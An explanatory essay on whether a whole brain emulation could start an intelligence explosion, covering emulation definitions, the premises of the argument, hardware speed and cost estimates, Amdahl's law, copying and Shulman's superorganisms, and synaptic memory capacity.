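# Could a digital copy of a human brain start an intelligence explosion?

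## What a brain emulation is and what the argument claims

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. Writers also call it an upload, an em or a whole brain emulation. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. The idea attracts attention because it might put a human-level mind into a computer before anyone has worked out how minds think, and because some writers expect such a copy to become far more capable than any human soon after it starts running.

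The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software made for another. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish emulation from simulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that much of the later writing draws on. A simulation only has to give the right outward results, while an emulation has to reproduce the internal process that leads to them. In their formal version, a system has a state x that changes step by step under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it gives outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f when the states of the two systems are matched one to one.

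No brain copy could meet that definition exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the copy and the original would grow until the two behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the copy's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

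### Scanning, modelling and running

Emulating a brain would take three steps. First, a laboratory would preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and scan them all finely enough to see the thinnest connections, some only 50 nanometres across or less. Most of the experts who met in Oxford in 2007 to plan the roadmap thought this required a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Next, software would turn the images into a model by tracing each cell, finding the synapses (the junctions through which one neuron affects the next), identifying the cell types and giving each part the numbers that govern its behaviour. This step works only if neuroscientists already know how such small parts behave. Finally, a computer would run the model with a simulated body and surroundings.

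All this assumes that a modeller can ignore detail below some level, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following every atom, because the small-scale and large-scale processes run almost independently. This doesn't work for turbulent fluids. For the brain, most of the Oxford group expected this level to lie between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemicals inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

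A brain emulation can succeed to different degrees. A modest one would show the general activity of a brain, such as waking or deep sleep. A better one would behave and learn as humans in general do, and the best would also keep most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain it copies. An intelligence explosion needs this last kind, because the copy has to work as a researcher and keep learning on the job.

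### Copying without understanding

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described a world in which neuroscientists can model the brain's small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, but still do not understand its larger organisation. Each unit has a limited set of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. Hanson argued that good enough models of every unit, connected according to a map of the brain, should together respond to inputs much as the original brain would. He compared this with moving a program to a new kind of machine, which programmers can do if they know the program's language, even if they do not know how the program works.

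Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Someone can know how a piece of the brain's cortex is organised and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way. Suppose that rhythms shared by many neurons bind separate features into a single concept. A modeller who had never heard of this theory, but who got the neurons and their connections right, would reproduce the rhythms too. The modeller would know how each part behaves but lack mechanistic understanding, which is knowledge of how the parts produce thinking. Scientists still need some grasp of function to decide which data matter and to tell whether a trial emulation is working, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not claim otherwise.

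Tim Tyler criticises the comparison with porting in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*. He points out that when engineers port a program, most of the complexity is in the program, and the emulator is simple by comparison, or nobody would bother to write one. He thinks that much of a brain's complexity is in its fine structure, which the emulator's builders have to get right, and that there is no natural line between the program and the machine it runs on. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects the copying to be easy, but it doesn't show that people who had finished the job would know how their copy thinks. If anything, the comparison helps sceptics of an intelligence explosion, because a programmer who ports a program without understanding it has a working program but still doesn't know how to improve it.

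Emulation differs from the other ways of building an intelligent machine because its makers start with a scan of a brain that evolution and one person's life produced. They have no procedure for creating that brain that they could improve and run again. Artificial neural networks borrow from the brain only loosely, connecting simplified neurons in simple patterns without copying any particular person. In machine learning, developers write a starting system and a learning procedure, and the system acquires its abilities from data or experience. They may understand the finished network no better than they would understand a copied brain, but they can repeat the process with a better procedure, more data or a larger network.

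### What an intelligence explosion is

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

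The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned this into a step-by-step argument in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that if people build AI, they will soon be able to extend it to AI+. An AI+ can create a system more intelligent than any its own creators could have made, and that system can do the same. Enough repetitions lead to AI++, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the process.

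The repetition depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence led to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence would keep rising but level off about 21 percent above its starting point, so there would be no explosion.

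Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence, so a mind that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. He treats a "speed explosion", in which faster minds design faster computers for themselves, as a separate idea. He also doubts that emulation is an "extendible method", meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Past a certain point, a better emulation is only a closer likeness of the same brain. He compares this to human reproduction, where better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Chalmers thinks emulations could still speed up the arrival of AI+ by working fast or in large groups, by being modified, or by teaching scientists how the brain works, but some other method would have to supply the increase in intelligence.

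Good wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires more understanding of the brain, of thought, or of both. He briefly considered copying a brain without that understanding, and guessed that simulating all of a person's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. He added that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, double the price would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. This is close to the idea that more hardware makes a better mind.

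### The argument in five premises

Put together from several writers, the case for an explosion that begins with a brain copy runs as follows.

1. Digital hardware is fast, exact and expandable.
2. A mind that runs on digital hardware acquires those properties.
3. They make the mind a much better researcher than the human original.
4. It can turn its research on itself, and improve itself without understanding how it works.
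5. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so that the gains compound.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is a separate claim, though it looks like a restatement of the first. Suppose we emulate a person who cannot multiply two four-digit numbers in their head. The processor running the emulation can multiply such numbers exactly and very fast, but the emulated person still gets lost halfway through, because the processor's multiplications all go into working out what each neuron does next. Memory works the same way. The computer stores the state of every simulated synapse without error, but if those synapses change in the way that makes people forget, the emulated person forgets too, so flawless recall would suggest an error in the emulation.

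Sandberg and Bostrom explain that a successful emulation behaves like the original, "possibly with a speed difference". A faster processor performs the same updates sooner. Saving, pausing and copying do not change the updates either, because an operator does these things to the program from outside. Expanding the mind's memory is harder, because an extra disk can hold more copies of the mind but is not connected to anything the mind uses to remember. In 1965, Good estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that the computers of his day could store as many without much difficulty. But he found people's ability to recall the right item nearly magical, and more storage does not provide that ability.

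To defend premise 2 for memory and logic, one therefore has to add something. One could change the model so that the copy remembers or reasons better, but somebody must know what to change, which is also the problem with premise 4. Or one could give the copy tools. Good pictured his machine with an ordinary computer "at its beck and call" and a large store of information. But tools don't change the mind itself, and people with biological brains can use them too.

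The remaining premises do not follow automatically either. A fast copy has more time to think, but this makes it a better researcher only to the extent that a lack of thinking time limits research. Premise 4 omits Good's condition, which was a better understanding of the brain or of thought. Premise 5 restates the proportionality thesis for a mind that began as a copy rather than a design.

### From Moravec's speed control to a perfect memory

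The roboticist Hans Moravec told an early and influential version of the story in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). A surgeon, probably a machine, replaces a patient's brain with simulations, about 100 neurons at a time, while the patient stays awake and checks each simulation by pressing a button. Once the mind is in the computer, the patient finds a control labelled "speed" and turns it up a thousandfold. Moravec called this a minor first step. He put more weight on a port through which the patient can read out, copy, examine and improve the program. He thought merging the memories of two copies would have to wait until somebody adequately understood how the programs that make up a human are organised. He attached no such condition to improving oneself, although it is hard to see why that should need less understanding.

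A decade later Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, wrote that once the transfer is complete "many of your old limitations melt away". The patient can control its speed and be copied immediately, but its memory has to be enlarged later. Moravec expects that a mind running a thousand times faster would soon grow bored, so he has it alter its own program to delay boredom. Its trains of thought then become so involved that it needs more short-term memory. It also needs more long-term memory, because it now experiences a month of events as nearly a century. The patient makes these changes deliberately, but Moravec does not explain how it finds the right places to make them. His surgeon, unlike Hanson's modellers, starts with a comprehensive understanding of the brain's architecture, so perhaps the patient can use that knowledge.

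In 1994, Hanson forecast a different kind of explosion, one of population, in which uploads would run fast and copy themselves in great numbers. He also suggested that their mental capacity might be limited, so that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience they might go mad or lose the ability to learn new things.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), three researchers at the University of Louisville, made the boldest version of the argument in *Uploading Brain into Computer*. They asked who should be uploaded first, and argued that the choice matters because emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence. They wrote that the copy will be "born" with "perfect, infallible memory" and will process in a fraction of a second what takes people hours. In Moravec's account, such improvements came from later modifications, but here the copy has them from the start. Yet on the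 same page they describe the emulation as an exact replica of the original personality, with that person's memories and values, and they assume throughout that nobody could tell it from the original brain. The copy cannot have perfect memory on its first day and also be an exact replica, because the original forgot things. Their abstract makes the more defensible claim that such copies would probably evolve quickly, or undergo modification, until they became superintelligent.

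### Three lists of digital advantages

Part of the confusion may come from lists that cover digital minds of every kind. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers brain copies and designed AI together, as does *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of ten items from Bostrom's book. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists six advantages that grow with computing power. The table combines the main entries from these lists. Its last column shows which advantages any program has and which require a mind that someone can modify.

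| Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any software |
| Copies and backups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any software |
| Hardware that owners can replace or extend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any software |
| Larger working memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Modifiable mind |
| Wider channels for taking in information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Modifiable mind |
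| Direct sharing of memories or skills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Modifiable mind |
| New mental modules and algorithms | Yes | Yes | No | Modifiable mind |
| Freedom from bias and boredom | Yes | No | No | Modifiable mind |
| Full co-operation among copies | Yes | Yes | No | Copying for some of it, a modifiable mind for the rest |

Most of the lower rows follow Sotala, who says these advantages shrink the harder minds are to understand and modify. A designer can make an AI easy to alter and even let it read its own design documents. Sotala expects uploads to have a harder time, especially if they arrive before anyone fully understands the brain. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom similarly says that minds can swap memories only if they store them in a common format, so first-generation emulations could not do it easily. He also warns against comparing a person's working memory,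 the four or five items one can hold in mind at once, with a computer's RAM. He expects digital minds to have larger working memories, but someone would have to engineer the increase in a brain copy.

The DeepMind list needs even more care when applied to brain copies. Genewein and colleagues start from the fact that people know an AI's full code, and they take their examples from today's language models, which learned from text in bulk, can read several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. A copied brain would still read a book line by line, as the original did, but faster.

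Editability, another item in Bostrom's list, does not fit either label well. Numbers in any program are easy to change, and Bostrom suggests adding neurons to some area of an emulated cortex, or making them more excitable, to see what happens. Such changes could improve the mind or damage it. Researchers might try to find out which by testing many altered copies, without knowing why any of them works.

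Copying can also stand in for modification. Removing fatigue and boredom directly would require editing the mind. Sotala describes a cruder method, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. An operator saves a snapshot of an emulation while it is rested and keen, runs it until it tires, deletes it, and starts again from the snapshot. This provides a fresh worker after each restart without requiring anyone to understand what makes a brain tired. However, each restart also loses whatever the deleted copy had learned since the snapshot.

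## How fast a copy could run and how many copies there could be

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. He concludes that because neurons are slow, the brain cannot quickly do anything that takes many steps in a row, so it has to do many things at once. He does not conclude that a mind on a computer would think ten million times faster, even though the processor's rate is ten million times higher.

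A computer's advantage in clock speed doesn't tell us how fast a mind would run on it. The brain's 86 billion neurons all work at the same time. A computer has far fewer processors, so each one has to simulate many neurons, and it needs hundreds of operations to work out what one neuron does in a ten-thousandth of a second. Making up for the shortage of processors uses most of the advantage in clock speed.

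A more useful measure is the real-time factor, the number of seconds of mental life an emulation has per second of clock time. An emulation with a factor of 5 does five years of thinking in one year, while one with a factor of 0.1 takes ten seconds to do one second of thinking.

### One step of a simulation

Simulators usually move a brain forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each second of mental life takes ten thousand steps. In each step, every chip first calculates the new voltage of each of its neurons from the present voltage and the signals that have just arrived, and records a spike if the voltage has crossed a threshold. The chips then deliver the spikes. A neuron typically sends signals to a few thousand others, many of them on other chips, so messages have to cross a network, and the receiving chip has to look up each synapse and adjust the neuron it connects to. Finally, the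 chips synchronise, each waiting until it has every signal due by then before starting the next step.

Each step starts from the results of the last, so the steps have to run in order. To make an emulation think faster, engineers have to make the chips finish each step sooner. At N times real time, the chips have 100/N microseconds per step.

How long each simulation step takes depends on how many chips share the work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, estimates that a simulation on the scale of a human brain needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 arithmetic operations a second. Nearly all of the arithmetic goes into synapses, and software can avoid most of it. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9 percent of steps no spike arrives at a given synapse. A program can skip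 the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculate in one go how it has changed since the last one. This "event-driven" method might reduce the total arithmetic by a factor of ten to fifty. It saves little memory, because the computer still has to store the state of every synapse.

Memory therefore determines how many chips are needed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so 1 to 3 petabytes would fill 12,500 to 37,500 of them. A reasonable range for one emulation is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a middle figure of 20,000. With 20,000 chips, each would handle 4.3 million neurons. A fairly realistic neuron model, which divides the cell into five compartments and tracks the electric currents in each, takes about 345 operations per step, or about 1.5 billion for all the neurons on a chip. An H100 can do about 130 trillion operations a second on this kind of work,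 so updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds per step.

| Real-time factor | Time for one step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None: about 1 too few |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None: about 10 too few |

At five times human speed, the chips have 9 microseconds to deliver the spikes and synchronise, which looks tight but possible. At ten times, they run out of time before delivering any spikes. The copy could therefore run at less than nine times human speed, even though the chips have a ten-million-fold advantage in clock speed.

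Ten times human speed is possible in principle. Doubling the number of chips to 40,000 would halve the number of neurons on each, and each chip could update its neurons in under 6 microseconds, but the emulation would cost twice as much to run. Extra chips would not remove every delay. In *Constructive community race*, a review of simulators, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) note that launching a piece of work on a graphics chip took at least 2.5 microseconds on one Nvidia system. One popular simulator does this four times per step, so these launches alone limit it to about ten times real time.

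### What one copy would cost, and how far to trust the figures

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The full range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If a copy ran on 20,000 chips at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, so the copy would cost 40 times as much as the person, or 200 times as much if it ran only at human speed.

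These figures are rough and rest on some generous assumptions. Storing everything that changes when a brain learns would take about 3.5 petabytes, or more than 40,000 chips. With 20,000 chips, which hold only 1.6 petabytes, engineers would have to leave out more than half of the synapses, starting with the weakest. Nobody has shown that a copied mind would survive this. In addition, H100-equivalents measure processing power, but an emulation mainly needs memory, and newer chips don't always offer the two in the same proportion as an H100.

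The speed looks optimistic too, because the 11 microseconds cover arithmetic but not the time it takes to fetch synapses from memory. Suppose that 80 trillion synapses remain and that each receives one spike a second. Each chip then holds 4 billion synapses, of which about 400,000 are active in any one step. Reading and rewriting each active synapse moves about 64 bytes, or 26 megabytes in total. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second at best, so this would take about 9 microseconds. But the active synapses are scattered across memory, and programs with scattered memory access usually reach only 10 to 30 percent of the best rate. The transfer would then take 28 to 85 microseconds, for a real-time factor of about 1 to 3. Storing synapses that become active together next to each other could improve this. Still, a factor of 5 looks more like an upper limit for this hardware than a likely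 result, and brains that fire more often than once a second would run more slowly.

### The largest simulations so far

Existing simulations are much slower than that. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a run with 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The simulation slowed down as it had more spikes to deliver. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), which Lu, Du and colleagues published in a journal in 2024, gives the same 65-second figure.

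*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using 11.2 million processor cores. The main stage of the computation took a little under 50 minutes, but the paper gives no real-time factor for it. The program performed 24.44 quadrillion operations a second, only around 1 percent of the roughly 2.2 quintillion that those nodes could in theory perform. This fits the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that memory and the connections between chips now limit large simulations more than processing power does.

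To fit so many synapses into memory, Feng and colleagues used a method that would not work for a copied person. They estimated from brain scans roughly how strongly each region connects to the others, but their program drew the individual synapses at random. Instead of storing them, the program could regenerate the same synapses from a short seed whenever a neuron fired. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. A copy of a particular person would need that person's actual synapses, so the computer would have to store each one. It would also have to change them as the person learned, which this model does not do.

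Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation by Kuriyama and colleagues that used more detailed neurons but modelled only the cortex of a mouse. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has yet combined human scale, detailed neurons and real-time speed, even in a simulation without learning.

### The case for much higher speeds

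Someone who expects fast emulations can reply that all these programs ran on machines designed for other work. Specialised hardware has run small networks much faster. In 2014, the neuroscientists Potjans and Diesmann published a model of the circuit under one square millimetre of cortex, which has become a standard test for brain simulators. According to *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024), it has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. At first, computers needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. According to Senk and colleagues, the best ordinary processors and graphics chips reached about two to four times real time in the competition that followed. In 2023, a system of 35 boards with reconfigurable chips, whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular task, ran the model at 20 times real time.

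Senk and colleagues think such designs could plausibly reach 100 times real time with more modern chips. The BrainScaleS system, built around a silicon wafer, runs at 10,000 times real time. It gives each neuron its own electronic circuit that behaves like the cell, so no processor has to work through a list of neurons. However, only a scaled-down version of the test circuit fits on the system so far.

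A whole human brain, however, has about 1.1 million times as many neurons as the square-millimetre test circuit. At the same number of neurons per board, it would need 39 million of the boards that reached a factor of 20. Power would also be a problem. That system used about 48 billionths of a joule each time a synapse passed on a spike. If each of a brain's 170 trillion synapses did this once a second, an emulation would draw about 8 megawatts at human speed and 160 megawatts at 20 times human speed. Running the emulation faster would not reduce the energy used per thought, because the hardware would do the same work in less time.

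Distance also limits how fast a copy could run. At 100 times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, in which light travels about 200 metres through a glass fibre. Senk and colleagues put the delay at about half a microsecond for a modern connection between computers and 5 microseconds for an older one. A simulation can tolerate some delay, because signals in a real brain also take time to arrive. In the model that Feng and colleagues ran, the average spike had 76 steps to reach its target, and their program used this time to send messages while the processors carried on calculating. Only spikes with the shortest delays have to arrive by the next step, so a designer could keep the neurons involved on the same chip or close together.

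Simpler neuron models would also help. Simulating a neuron as five compartments takes roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic as simulating it as a single point. If point neurons are good enough, the 11-microsecond update would shrink to about a tenth of a microsecond, although fetching the synapse data would take as long as before. Nobody yet knows whether a copy simplified this way would keep the person's abilities.

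In 2020, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a central estimate of 10^15 operations a second for matching the brain. That is 10,000 times less than the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues, and about what a single H100 can do on the work that suits it best. But Carlsmith was estimating how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does given the right software, and a scan doesn't provide that software. Somebody would have to find out which parts of the brain's activity don't matter, or train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. This network might accurately predict the next few seconds of behaviour, but it is much less clear that it would still develop like the original after a year of work.

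Hanson used the same figure of 10^15 instructions a second in 1994, together with 10^15 bits of memory. He imagined running an upload on tiny mechanical computers built to atomic precision, which the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed but nobody has built. The upload would have a body 7 millimetres tall, think 260 times faster than a person and use 16 watts. Hanson chose that speed to match the body, not because the computer could go no faster. A person is about 260 times taller than 7 millimetres, and he expected such a small body to move about 260 times faster. His machine would perform 2.6 × 10^17 instructions a second. If a brain needs 10^19, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, the same machine would run it at about 1/38 of human speed, though event-driven software might bring it back to near human speed.

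No known law of physics rules out a mind that runs a hundred times faster than ours, but it would need purpose-built hardware on a scale nobody has attempted. The first copies would more likely run at close to human speed, on the kinds of chip that data centres already have.

### Why faster thinking gives less than it promises

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a fraction p of the job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

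1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If 95 percent of a job speeds up (p = 0.95), the whole job can become at most 20 times faster, however many times faster that part runs (s), because the remaining 5 percent still takes its full time.

The law explains why adding chips to a simulation eventually stops helping. Feng and colleagues ran a model of half a brain on different numbers of nodes. Quadrupling the nodes from 2,304 to 9,216 made it about 3.7 times faster, but doubling them again to 18,432 made it only about 1.5 times faster, because the processors now finished their calculations before all the messages had arrived. More hardware makes it easier to run a bigger brain than to run the same brain faster. The whole-brain model still got almost the full speedup from the doubling to 18,432 nodes, because each node had twice as much to calculate as in the half-brain model.

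Amdahl's law also applies to an emulated researcher's working day. A biologist might spend 60 percent of a project thinking, reading and writing, and 40 percent waiting for cells to grow and equipment to finish. An emulation of that biologist running at five times human speed would complete projects 1.9 times as fast. At a thousand times human speed, it would complete them just under 2.5 times as fast, and no increase in speed could raise that figure above 2.5. An emulated mathematician who spends 95 percent of the time thinking would complete projects about 4.2 times as fast at five times human speed, with an upper limit of 20 times.

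Other people can slow an emulation down too. Hanson expected fast uploads to master books quickly, but he thought people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues. While most colleagues were ordinary humans and most physical processes ran at a pace that suits humans, a very fast upload might not be worth the extra hardware. Its computers would also seem slower to it, and messages from the other side of the world would seem to take longer. Hanson thought this would change once whole communities of uploads adopted the same high speed. They would no longer have to wait for slower colleagues, but a cell culture would still grow at its usual rate.

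### Train once, copy many times

Copying gets around some of these limits because it adds workers without making any of them faster. It is also the advantage that depends least on how the mind works. Each human expert takes decades to raise and educate, but upload copies are, in Hanson's words, "immediately ready to become productive members of society". If an emulated engineer spent a subjective year learning a new field at five times human speed, the hardware would cost about $70 million. Every copy made after that would already know the field. Storing a 1.6-petabyte snapshot at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $32,000 a month, less than running the emulation for an hour.

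The available hardware limits the number of copies. Suppose the forecast is right that the world's AI chips will amount to about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If each copy needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, all of these chips together could run 2,000 copies. Their owners already use them for other things, so 1 percent is a more realistic share, which would run 20 copies. That number would rise to 40 if each copy needed only 10,000 H100-equivalents and fall to 10 if each needed 40,000. Twenty copies would do the work of about 100 people if they ran at five times human speed, or 20 people if they ran at human speed.

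A hundred excellent researchers could achieve a lot, but a large company or university employs many more. Even with every AI chip in the world, the 2,000 copies would do the work of only about 10,000 people. The population explosion that Hanson described would require much cheaper hardware, much more of it, or a far more compact emulation.

Copies also help most when a job divides into parts that different workers can do at the same time, which often isn't the case. Senk and colleagues say that in their own field, running many simulations side by side is often no substitute for running one quickly, because researchers need the result of one simulation before they know what to try next. In such work, extra speed helps more than an extra copy.

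### Superorganisms and the limits of identical workers

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an operator could get more work from emulations by replacing tired copies with fresh ones. The operator could save an emulation's state regularly and restart it from the point where it performed best. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn what it needed, and the operator would then take a new snapshot and divide the job among copies made from it. Shulman guesses that restarting emulations from snapshots might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

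If restarts could replace all sleep and leisure, each of the 20 copies could work 168 hours a week instead of 40. The group would then do as much as about 420 full-time employees, up from 100. Losing what was learned before each restart would hardly matter to someone checking a contract, but it would matter more to a scientist who has worked on the same problem for months and may not know which half-formed thoughts to write down for the next copy. Shulman said that the gains from restarts might act as a "one-time flat multiplier", so an organisation that already restarts its workers at their best can't get the same gain again. He expected more from experiments on how to teach or alter copies, which would involve testing large numbers of them and keeping the best.

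All this requires emulations that accept being deleted. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He compares such groups to the cells of a body and to colonies of social insects. Most people would presumably refuse to live for an hour and then vanish, but he points out that copies of one willing person could fill any number of jobs. Some people might consider deletion no worse than forgetting an evening, and others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies.

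It is easier to agree with this in a survey than to accept it an hour before being deleted. Shulman suggests that operators could test copies in staged situations and examine their software for signs of disloyalty. A short life would also leave a copy little time to change its mind or its values. An employer could therefore keep starting new workers from a snapshot whose loyalty it had already checked.

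He argues that such groups would outcompete others in a free market. If copies are cheap, their owners will make more of them until wages fall to the cost of running the hardware. Even a small advantage in productivity then lets one family of copies outbid the rest, and workers who insist on their own survival can no longer pay for it. A state could use the same loyalty by staffing its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted person, replacing each after a short time so that none drifted from the original's views. It could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Rival states could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side.

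The argument about incentives is persuasive only if copies cost less than human workers. At $40,000 an hour, nobody would use them to fill ordinary jobs or staff a police force. The pressures Shulman describes would begin only after costs had fallen by a factor of hundreds.

Even with cheaper hardware, a group of identical workers would be worse at some tasks than a group of different people. Hanson expected a large family of copies to do well in trades such as contract law, where customers value a standard service with a known reputation, but less well where creativity matters, because its members would think too much alike. They would also tend to make the same mistakes. If n people estimate a quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average answer is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For independent people, ρ is zero and the variance keeps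 shrinking as more of them join. If copies of one person have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them can only halve the variance, which two independent people could also do.

The same goes for checking each other's work. A copy may catch another copy's random mistake, but it will probably miss one that comes from a belief they share. An operator could make the copies more varied by having them study different subjects or by scanning several people. Each new line of training would cost about $70 million per subjective year in running time, and each additional person would need to be scanned.

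## Memory inside the copied brain

Running a brain copy faster, or running many copies, does not change how well each one remembers. That depends on how a brain stores memories, which differs from how a disk stores files.

### How a brain keeps and loses memories

Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories are stored in the strengths of synapses. Suppose you meet a new neighbour called Ruth. Her face, her name and the place where you meet each activate some neurons, and the synapses between neurons that are active together grow stronger. When you see her face again, it activates some of those neurons, and the stronger synapses help to activate the rest, including the neurons for her name. The brain remembers the meeting by rebuilding a pattern of activity from part of it. The memory is spread across many synapses, each of which also takes part in many other memories.

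This is why people can recall a whole song from its first few notes. It also explains some memory failures. If Ruth looks like a former colleague, the memories of the two people share neurons, and her face may bring up the colleague's name. Psychologists call this interference. Memories also fade as synapses weaken or as later learning changes them. Because the brain rebuilds a memory at each recall, it can add things that never happened.

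Psychologists can produce such false memories with a list of words. After reading "bed", "tired" and "wake", many people are sure they also read "sleep". According to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, activity can spread from the words on the list to the related word, and people then fail to check where their memory of it came from.

A faithful emulation would make the same mistakes as the original brain, and it would also forget, even if the computer stored its synapses exactly. Running at five times human speed, it would forget a week's events as thoroughly as a person does, but in a fifth of the time.

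### Three measures of capacity

Estimates of the brain's memory run from about a hundred megabytes to several petabytes, mainly because they measure different things.

The petabyte figures refer to the data needed to describe a brain. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and it takes around 100 bits to record which cells each one joins and its location, type and strength. That makes 1.7 × 10^16 bits, or about 2 petabytes. A running emulation that learns needs about 3.5 petabytes. Much of this data has little to do with remembering. It includes the wiring for breathing and seeing, and a large part of it only records which neuron connects to which.

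Recording a synapse's strength takes much less information than describing the whole synapse. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how much in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* by studying the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. They looked for places where one neuron's outgoing fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference between them would show how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. They measured the small bumps on which the synapses sit, because bigger bumps go with stronger synapses.

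They based their estimate on 17 such pairs from three rats. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation was only 8.3 percent of the average volume, while the largest bumps were about 60 times the size of the smallest. The researchers then asked how many sizes would fit into that range if an observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. Their formula gives

log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

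Picking one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits, since 2^4.7 is about 26.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same tissue with another statistical method and found 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.59 bits per synapse. The standard error is 5.4 sizes, so this result is consistent with the earlier count. But because the two studies share their data, they don't show whether synapses in other parts of the brain are equally precise. Some evidence suggests they are not. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* describes synapse size in one type of neuron in the mouse's visual cortex as the sum of a part with two possible values and a part that varies continuously. Only the two-valued part matched between paired synapses. The continuous part may be random fluctuation, in which case such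 a synapse stores closer to one bit.

If every human synapse stores between 1 and 4.7 bits, the whole brain stores about 20 to 100 terabytes, but only an observer who could inspect each synapse directly could read all of it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes this total from the amount that a network can store and safely retrieve through its own neurons' signals.

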